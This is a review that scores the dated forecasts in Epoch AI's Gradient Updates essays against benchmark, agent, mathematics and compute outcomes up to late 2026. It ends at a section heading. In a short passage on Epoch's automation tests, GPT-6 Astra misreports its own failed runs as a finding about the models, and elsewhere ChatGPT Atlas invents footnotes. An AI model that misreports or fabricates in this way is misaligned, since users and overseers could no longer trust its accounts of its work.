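# Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter: its predictions scored against events

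## The newsletter and the rules for scoring it

Gradient Updates is a newsletter of signed essays about artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, which publishes it, is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and data centers and studies where the technology is heading. Some essays explain how a single model works or how much electricity a chatbot uses. Others estimate how large a training run could get, or discuss when AI will be able to take over most jobs. Many contain predictions with a number or a date, and by December 2026 a good share of those dates had passed.

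Epoch AI launched the newsletter in December 2024. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher there, led it and wrote most of the early issues. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) promised one topic a week, in a form looser than a paper and more substantial than a news brief. The first two issues covered US export controls on chips for China and the shrinking size of the leading language models. Epoch AI counted 37 issues for 2025 in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), published on December 23, and 40 in its annual impact report (2026). The difference may be due to late December issues or a different way of counting. By June 2026, Epoch AI's site map listed 58 essays.

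Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* publishes opinion essays by individual authors, some of them guests. Epoch states on the index page that the posts "are not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole", and in its impact report it describes them as "speculative forays". Each forecast is therefore attributed to the person who signed it, since the authors' forecasts sometimes differ by decades.

### Who wrote it

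Besides Erdil, the newsletter's authors include Matthew Barnett, Josh You, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Greg Burnham and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla. The early group broke up in the spring of 2025. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), Barnett, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil presented a start-up that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents learn to do jobs, with the eventual aim of automating all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Erdil and Besiroglu planned to stay about another month. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that four people in all left for Mechanize. Erdil's forecasts therefore come mostly from the newsletter's first months, and from April 2025 he and Barnett had a commercial stake in the automation they had been writing about.

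By 2026 the newsletter was more collaborative. Of the ten essays that Epoch listed between late May and late August, seven had two or more authors. Ho co-wrote five, and new authors included Alexander Barry, Campbell Hutcheson and Luke Emberson. The list on the newsletter's own page stops at August 27. Similar essays, most of them co-written by Lynette Bye, continued to appear on Epoch AI's Substack into October, but it is unclear whether they count as Gradient Updates. The ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, dated November 4 to December 3, 2026, are reports, short data notes and a topic overview, not newsletter essays.

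### Terms and benchmarks

Many of the forecasts rest on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. Each operation is one FLOP, so 3e26 FLOP means 3 × 10^26 operations. FLOP *per second* measures speed. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Multiplying that by the roughly one billion seconds a person lives before the age of 30 gives 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for the brain's "training".

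A model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, it learns from a very large body of existing data, mostly text. Reasoning training comes afterward and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and gets a reward for correct answers. A forecast about "compute" can be right about one stage and wrong about the other.

Compute stock means all the AI chips that a company or the world has available, whatever they are used for. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts measure the stock in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. For example, Epoch AI counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100 equivalents.

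Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for humans are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Erdil's explanation is that natural selection has had a very long time to perfect skills that are both old and important for survival, such as sight and movement, whereas abstract reasoning is too recent for that. Erdil therefore predicts that AI will automate mathematics, research and software engineering comparatively early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons late. As a rough test, Erdil suggests that the wider the gap at a task between the median person and the best, given equal training time, the sooner a machine should manage it.

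Two benchmarks come up often. FrontierMath is Epoch's own collection of unpublished mathematics problems, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts them by difficulty, from undergraduate level up to research mathematics in Tier 4. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the institute corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, which together make up 42% of the set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Forecasts made in 2025 about FrontierMath refer to the version that still had these errors.

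SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real problem reports from public Python projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark, which it published in 2024. Its engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If all 82 were unsolvable, no model could score above 84%, yet Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Either many of the flawed problems can be solved, or models have information that the problem text leaves out. OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation, since every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording for some tasks. Epoch AI's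 *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports that a February 2026 upgrade to Epoch's test setup raised scores on its own.

### The scoring procedure

The procedure has four steps.

1. Select the claims that have a date or a number. "AI will matter a great deal" is out; "90% on this benchmark by the end of the year" is in.
2. Fix the resolution, meaning the outcome that would settle the forecast, in the terms the author was using at the time. This includes the version of a benchmark, who runs the test, and whether revenue means a year's total or a current rate.
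3. Find a source that establishes the outcome, and note its date.
4. Give a verdict.

Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It is *right* if the event happened on time or the number fell within the uncertainty of the data. It is *close* if the number missed but the change was in the predicted direction and between half and double the predicted size. It is *wrong* if the number was further off than that or the event did not happen by its date. A forecast whose date falls after early December 2026 is *leaning one way* if the evidence so far clearly favors one outcome, and *still open* if it does not. The half-and-double boundary is arbitrary, but some boundary has to be set before the results come in.

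A verdict hides how large a miss was, so point forecasts (single predicted numbers, usually the author's median) also get a measure:

share of the predicted gain = (outcome − starting value) / (forecast − starting value)

A value of 1 is a perfect forecast. A value below 1 means the author expected too much change, and a value above 1 means too little. As an example, this table applies the measure to a survey that Epoch AI reviewed in one of the newsletter's essays. In the survey, 421 people, recruited mainly by the website AI Digest, predicted AI progress for 2025. The shares are calculated from the essay's figures.

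| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified, earlier starting value | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified, later starting value | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |

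The two SWE-bench rows have the same forecast and outcome and differ only in whether the starting value includes o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. That difference changes the share from 0.78 to 0.56. The starting value should be the best result known on the day the author published, which is not always easy to determine. Outcomes can also change, as when Epoch revised its result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

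The measure also exaggerates misses when quantities that multiply from year to year, such as revenue and compute, turn out higher than forecast. On a logarithmic scale, which compares growth factors, the revenue forecast scores about 1.5 instead of 2.27, still a large underestimate.

Forecasts in the form of a probability need a different measure, the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The score for each forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Survey respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three increases happened. The scores are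 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26. The respondents leaned the right way on two of the three questions but did slightly worse overall than if they had answered 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.

### How such scores mislead

Choosing claims from memory is a poor method because people remember the ones that proved spectacularly right or wrong. Taking every forecast an essay lists, including the dull ones, is safer. This still leaves a bias, because authors put numbers on benchmarks and revenue more readily than on how a workplace will change.

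Ambiguous wording makes some predictions hard to score. The survey question was about *annualized* revenue, meaning the current pace extended over a year. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant that, two clearly meant the full-year total, and the other 22 could have meant either. The two figures can differ widely. In an essay that Epoch AI published in early 2025, Erdil expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion that year, with $4.5 billion of it in the last quarter, which is $18 billion annualized. Erdil also expected AI agents to "struggle" with Pokémon games "for some time to come", and a scorer would have to define "struggle" before any source could settle that prediction.

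The same essay shows how several forecasts can depend on one estimate. Erdil assumed that new models would use ten times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimated that this was worth 17 months of algorithmic progress. He expected another ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress by the end of the year, for a total of 27. Without the jump in compute, the total would be only ten. The essay's predictions about programming, mathematics and agents all draw on the 27-month estimate, so a run of misses would be closer to one mistake than to a dozen, and a run of successes should be discounted in the same way.

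Epoch produces much of the data that its forecasts are scored against. It built FrontierMath, runs many of the tests that settle benchmark forecasts, and publishes widely used estimates of training compute and chip stocks. An error in its methods could therefore affect both the forecast and the outcome and make the two agree. Outside figures are better where they exist, but they have their own problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's own run, while OpenAI's announcement included a figure of at least 25%, reached under conditions that the public could not reproduce. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems is a separate concern, but at least one check is reassuring. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI holds and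 10 of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. If the model had benefited from seeing the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI holds.

A 30% forecast can be correct even if the event happens, because events with a true chance of 30% happen three times in ten. A single occurrence does favor a forecaster who said 60% over one who said 30%, by two to one. But showing that an author's 30% forecasts are too low requires many of them, and most of the newsletter's authors have published only a few.

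## Scoring the forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The newsletter's essay that is easiest to check is *AI progress is about to speed up*, published around the end of February 2025. Many observers felt at the time that AI had improved less than expected since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Erdil argued this was because training compute had barely grown. GPT-4 had used about ten times as much as the models before it, and over the next two years nearly every leading model used a similar amount or less. Progress came from better algorithms and data. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3, which by Erdil's estimate used more than ten times the compute of GPT-4. Erdil expected the other leading companies to follow during 2025.

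Erdil expected 27 months' worth of progress by the end of 2025, compared with about 24 months since GPT-4. The jump in compute accounted for 17 of those 27 months. That figure uses the high end of Epoch's estimates, at which better algorithms double the efficiency of training every five months. A tenfold increase in compute equals about 3.3 doublings, and 3.3 × 5 gives roughly 17 months. The high-end rate is the cautious choice for this argument, because if efficiency doubled only every eight months, the jump in compute alone would be worth about 27 months and the total would be 37.

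Grok 3 seemed to count against this, because it was only somewhat better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had probably used about twice the compute of GPT-4. Erdil replied that xAI's algorithms lagged behind its competitors' and that a fair test compares models from the same company. xAI used 10 to 15 times as much compute for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, and performance rose sharply, though Erdil conceded that part of the gain came from xAI catching up.

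Erdil expected progress to speed up unevenly. Models would improve a great deal at programming, mathematics, complex reasoning and short creative writing, because they already showed some competence there. They would still find it difficult to act independently on a computer and stay coherent through a long task. Erdil's numbers for the strong areas were too high, but the doubts about the weak ones were more accurate.

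### The benchmark forecasts

The table scores Erdil's two medians from the starting values that OpenAI's o3 had set in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start | Erdil's median for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of predicted gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 90% | 80.9% | 0.50 | Close |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 75% | 40.7% | 0.33 | Wrong |

The first verdict rests on a very small margin. A score a tenth of a point lower, at 80.8%, would have put the gain below half of what Erdil predicted, and on a 500-problem test that difference is half a problem. Scores passed 90% in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, so the forecast was at most about five months early. But by then OpenAI had found that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes, which makes the later scores poor evidence of programming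 skill.

The FrontierMath miss does not depend much on the starting value. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the outcome came from Epoch's, which often gives lower scores. Starting instead from Epoch's best result for o3, about 18.7%, raises Erdil's share to 0.39, which is still a miss.

Anson Ho made a similar mistake and later examined it in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an Epoch AI essay. In May 2025 Ho expected a score clearly above 50%, and in hindsight thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems would score near 75%. But a problem's level did not determine whether models could solve it, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without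 solving the problem properly. Ho also gave too much weight to o3, which had raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release.

Erdil's forecast for competitive programming did better. Erdil expected AI to become superhuman at it during 2025, "possibly by a significant margin". That September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). The forecast was right, though the contestants were students rather than the best contest programmers of any age, and a perfect score leaves the size of the margin unknown.

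Erdil also predicted that AI would still be unable to write a compiler from scratch for a language about as complex as Rust. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and writing one requires keeping a large design consistent across many files. No AI system is known to have written such a compiler by the end of 2025. This supports the prediction, although a lack of known examples is weaker evidence than a failed attempt.

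### Erdil against the survey

The 421 people in AI Digest's survey answered some of the same questions, so their forecasts make a useful comparison. They were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey asked them to predict year-end scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, and figures on revenue and public concern. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

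On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents' median of 88% was almost the same as Erdil's 90%, and both were too high. On FrontierMath, their median of 40% was nearly exact, while Erdil's 75% was far too high. Part of that gap comes from timing, because some respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3. Ho reports that their median was around 30% too low, while the median of those who answered afterward was around 10% too high, which would put it near 50% if Ho means percentage points. Erdil wrote two months after the announcement, so the later group is the fairer comparison, and its median was still closer to the actual score than Erdil's forecast.

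Erdil was optimistic about benchmarks, but Ho writes that Erdil expected full automation to take decades and thought benchmarks were a poor measure of progress toward it. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, but they were about as accurate as everyone else. The small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

The survey's most accurate forecast besides FrontierMath was for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a human expert scores 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, though the outcome covers only five of the seven problems. The respondents' largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the best model beat their median forecast by 20 points. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would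 draw attention to the danger.

Their other clear miss was on biological and similar weapons. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high. Many argued that a model was unlikely to help invent a truly new threat, and Ho thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's definition, a model also counted as high risk if it could give someone with basic training enough help to create a known kind of threat. The respondents did not expect models to give that much help either, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met this condition.

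The respondents' 80% ranges were reasonable on most benchmarks. Between 86% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and OSWorld (the test of computer use), compared with 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. Each percentage is based on a single outcome shared by all respondents, so it is weak evidence of how well they would do on other questions.

### What agents could do by the end of 2025

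An AI agent carries out a task by itself, for instance by clicking through websites or running programs. In early 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator struggled with the simplest computer tasks. Erdil predicted that by the end of the year agents would do three sample tasks reliably and without help, but would still be unable to do three others.

| Task | Erdil's forecast | Position on December 31, 2025 |
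|---|---|---|
| Find a suitable restaurant and book a table online | Agents can | Unsettled; "reliably" looks doubtful |
| Chart chess programs' ratings since 2015, using archived web pages | Agents can | Unsettled |
| List small companies with large cash holdings from US regulatory filings | Agents can | Unsettled |
| Finish a typical single-player video game, meaning over 80% of those released on Steam in 2025 | Agents cannot | Right |
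| Fix a nontrivial problem on a user's computer | Agents cannot | Probably right |
| Do nontrivial photo or video editing | Agents cannot | Probably right |

The closest evidence on reliability is mixed. The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, close to three times the 24.5% of a year earlier. But Ho notes that an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, and ordinary websites are harder for agents to use. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 6, 2026), Ho asked two agents to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. Anthropic's Claude, working through a browser extension, failed at the copying and pasting. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but made up the footnotes. The job is harder than booking a table, since it takes Ho about two hours when the article also has to go onto Epoch's website,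 but agents that fail at copying and pasting are hardly reliable.

The same essay supports Erdil's doubts about video games. Ho counted Claude's play at Pokémon among the signs of weakness in early 2026, though he noted that agents had become much better at it over the year. An agent that has trouble with one well-known game is far from finishing four-fifths of a year's releases. Ho also cites a finding by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. For visual computer use, that length was 40 to 100 times shorter than in METR's main figures, which mostly reflect software tasks.

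Several of these limits weakened during 2026. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a model that could fill out online forms, organize a calendar, install software and troubleshoot problems it saw on the screen. Such troubleshooting is close to Erdil's example of a computer that will not connect to the internet. OpenAI presented this as computer use beyond human ability, while Techzine doubted that Astra was a general breakthrough over Anthropic's Fable. The evidence on games is less clear. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release the leading models have played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, better than the median person, but a board game doesn't require fast visual reactions.

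AI has probably improved less at video work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, including video, animation, design and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. Erdil's example, changing the music on a video, is much easier than most of those projects, so the low overall rate does not prove that agents still fail at it.

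### Barnett's forecast for mathematics

Matthew Barnett's *The promise of reasoning models*, which Epoch AI published shortly after Erdil's essay, reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and it works best when checking is quick. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can judge huge numbers of attempts automatically, whereas a robot arm may need minutes to attempt loading a dishwasher once. Companies had also spent little on this stage of training. Erdil had estimated that it cost about $1 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions pre-training a model. Barnett therefore expected a leap like the one in the game of Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised most forecasters by defeating the champion Lee Sedol.

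Barnett gave "roughly a 3 in 5 chance" that, by the end of 2027, AI would autonomously prove arbitrary theorems better than top human mathematicians. To meet the criterion, an AI given 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement must have a higher average success rate than any individual mathematician could achieve in the same time.

The best evidence on autonomy came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Most also met the 30-day limit, taking an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing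 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

If each group answers one problem, the model made headway on about 9% of the problems. No mathematician has taken the same test, but one with 30 days for each of these open problems, which come from many fields, would probably make headway on far fewer. The 9% is not quite a success rate in Barnett's sense, because it can include progress short of a proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the results as resolving open problems or making substantial progress on them. Open problems are also an unusual sample. People would have a better chance with an arbitrary selection of statements, at least in their own fields, because a specialist could settle many ordinary ones within a month.

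In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not meet Barnett's condition that the AI work alone. But it removes one reason to doubt the forecast, the possibility that the deepest problems need ideas that AI could not contribute to.

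Two other results from the same month bear on the forecast. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians had proved that theorem in the 1990s, so the Fermat result shows that Fable 5.2 can write out formal proofs quickly, not that it can discover new ones.

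With a year to go, Barnett's forecast looks more likely to be right than wrong. Its Brier score will be (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if someone establishes by the end of 2027 that AI meets the criterion, and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if AI falls short. The main risk now is that nobody runs the comparison with human mathematicians, which would leave the outcome to judgment.

### Whether mathematics came before dependable agents

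Erdil and Barnett both predicted that AI would surpass people at mathematics while still being a poor substitute for an office worker. Barnett expected reliable computer-using agents to arrive "significantly later" than strong reasoning models and doubted that AI could automate its own research from end to end within a few years.

Erdil and Barnett gave different reasons. In the Moravec essay of December 2024, Erdil argued from evolution that perception and dexterity would be hardest to automate. Two months later he applied the same reasoning to independent action and long-term coherence, arguing that these also appeared early in animals. Barnett pointed to a lack of data. Written instructions for video-editing software are easy to find, he said, but the judgment of a good editor is not written down, and testing whether an edit works is slow and expensive.

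Ho's February 2026 essay put probabilities and dates on what AI would be able to do. Ho gave AI three tasks from work at Epoch and counted a result as a success only if it was good enough to use.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
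| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Many small errors after about forty comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho based the first estimate on METR's trend. Leading models could complete about half of software tasks that take a person six hours or so, and two doublings in a year would raise that length to about a day. Rebuilding the interface would take a person several days. For article writing, Ho had no trend to extend and called the forecast "vibes-based".

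Epoch later tested models on a broader set of its own tasks, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But a person would have had to revise or reject the output on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced nothing, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models. The one success was making basic charts, which Fable 5.1 did acceptably so often that Epoch dropped the task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work.

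Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the standard for employees. This makes success on all three of Ho's tasks by the end of December unlikely, though the paper did not repeat those tasks. Ho's year-end forecasts will therefore probably resolve "no", as their low probabilities implied. If all three tasks remain undone, the average Brier score will be 0.0075. That score is easy to get, since a forecaster need only doubt that hard things will happen within eleven months. Ho's dates for an even chance of success are a harder test, which is still unresolved.

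The order that Erdil and Barnett predicted has held so far, but the reasons for it are harder to confirm. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. It argues that researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Among the tasks that remain, human and machine difficulty appear to be opposites. The essay also notes that computer vision, once a standard example of a skill that machines could not match, improved dramatically around 2012.

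That criticism weakens the paradox as a general law, but Erdil's forecast, which named mathematics and software before the 2026 results, still came true. The criticism is stronger against the evolutionary explanation, because the successes in mathematics can be explained equally well by how easy the answers are to check. The essay suggests something close to Barnett's account when it says that AI may reason well in chess and poorly in law because only chess gives immediate, accurate feedback.

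Epoch's tests also fit Barnett's account somewhat better. The models did well at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where quality was a matter of judgment. One of Fable 5.1's failures was a cluttered graphic, although Epoch had supplied many examples of its style. Erdil's evolutionary argument had placed digital art among the tasks that AI would automate early. A company's choice of what to train for may also matter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Erdil's evolutionary argument doesn't explain why two such models would have different strengths.

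## Scoring the forecasts about training compute

Erdil's expectation of faster progress in 2025 depended on a forecast about hardware. In the essay Epoch AI published early that year, Erdil expected the leading companies to train their next models on around 100,000 H100s each, typically using about 3e26 FLOP. That would take about three months, since an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. Erdil also thought the new models would start out with about ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Erdil therefore expected them to cost two to three times as much per token (a word or part of a word, the unit companies charge by).

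A few models did reach roughly this size. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, took 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, $500 million would buy 2.5e26 FLOP, though the cost per operation differs between companies.

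But Erdil's forecast was about the typical model, and it was wrong. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Most of the best models released between GPT-4 and September 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while Erdil expected at least ten times. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that only two public models had passed 1e26 FLOP by April 2025. Runs of 3e26 FLOP may not have been typical even in 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including post-training. One reply notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

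This miss helps explain why Erdil's benchmark forecasts were too high. Without the jump in compute, only ten of the expected 27 months of progress remain, or 37%. The actual gains were 33% of those predicted on FrontierMath and 50% on SWE-bench Verified. The match may be partly luck, since scores do not rise in proportion to months of progress and reasoning training gave companies another way to improve their models.

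The price forecast was also wrong, with misses in both directions. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 and $150, 30 and 15 times as much, and GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10. xAI charged $3 and $15 for Grok 4. Erdil's description better fits GPT-6 Astra, which came about a year and a half later. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists its price as $10 and $50, 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra used only a third as many tokens as Sol for coding work, so a task at the highest setting cost about the same.

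### When reasoning training would catch up

In 2025 companies were increasing their spending on reasoning training much faster than on training as a whole. Josh You asked how long this could last in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, which Epoch AI published in May 2025. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Josh You took this to mean reasoning compute alone, because OpenAI's chart included an early version of o1 that had used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored about 25% on AIME, a hard mathematics contest. A model with so little training in total would probably have done very badly.

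Reasoning compute is part of total compute, so it cannot grow faster than the total forever. To estimate when it would have to slow, Josh You started from DeepSeek-R1, because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its own runs. Erdil had put R1's reasoning training at about 6e23 FLOP. The largest training runs used over 1e26 in total, at least 167 times as much, a gap of 2.2 factors of ten. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains three factors of ten a year, while total compute, growing fourfold a year, gains 0.6. The gap therefore shrinks by 2.4 factors of ten a year and closes in about 11 months. Josh You's range of three to five months for each tenfold increase gives 8 to 15 months, or January to August 2026 if the leading models were near R1's level when the essay appeared.

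The forecast's starting point, the amount of compute then used for reasoning training, was uncertain. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra matched R1 on benchmarks with about 1e23 FLOP of reasoning training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well with less than 1e20. Both had first been trained on the output of other reasoning models, so Josh You doubted that much could be inferred from them about o1 or o3.

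The tenfold pace has certainly ended. Had it continued from 6e23 FLOP in May 2025, a single model would have needed over 3e28 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Running all of them for a year at 40% of full speed would produce about 2e28 FLOP.

You was therefore right that growth would slow, but it is unclear whether it slowed because reasoning training had caught up. Companies do not usually publish how they divide compute between training stages, and You noted in May 2026 that Epoch had had little data on closed models' training compute since early 2025. Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with reasoning training having caught up, since a run of at most 1e26 FLOP leaves no room for it to keep multiplying. But the disclosure is equally consistent with reasoning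 training having stalled far below that level, for example because good practice problems ran short.

Josh You also wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" after convergence. This is a heavily hedged forecast, but the evidence so far points against a slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

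| Model | Released | Score | Points per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 160 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 4.0 |

Rounding and the choice of models could explain the small decline before the last row. The jump at the end also calls for some caution, because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on November 4. Still, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models.

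Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally, though mostly for an earlier period. It fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models' performance. On three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, progress had sped up, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The speed-up began with the first reasoning models in 2024, so it offers little evidence about what happens once their compute stops growing so fast. For that case, You had allowed for continued rapid progress if better data or algorithms had produced most of the gains.

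### Why GPT-5 was smaller, and whether GPT-6 was larger

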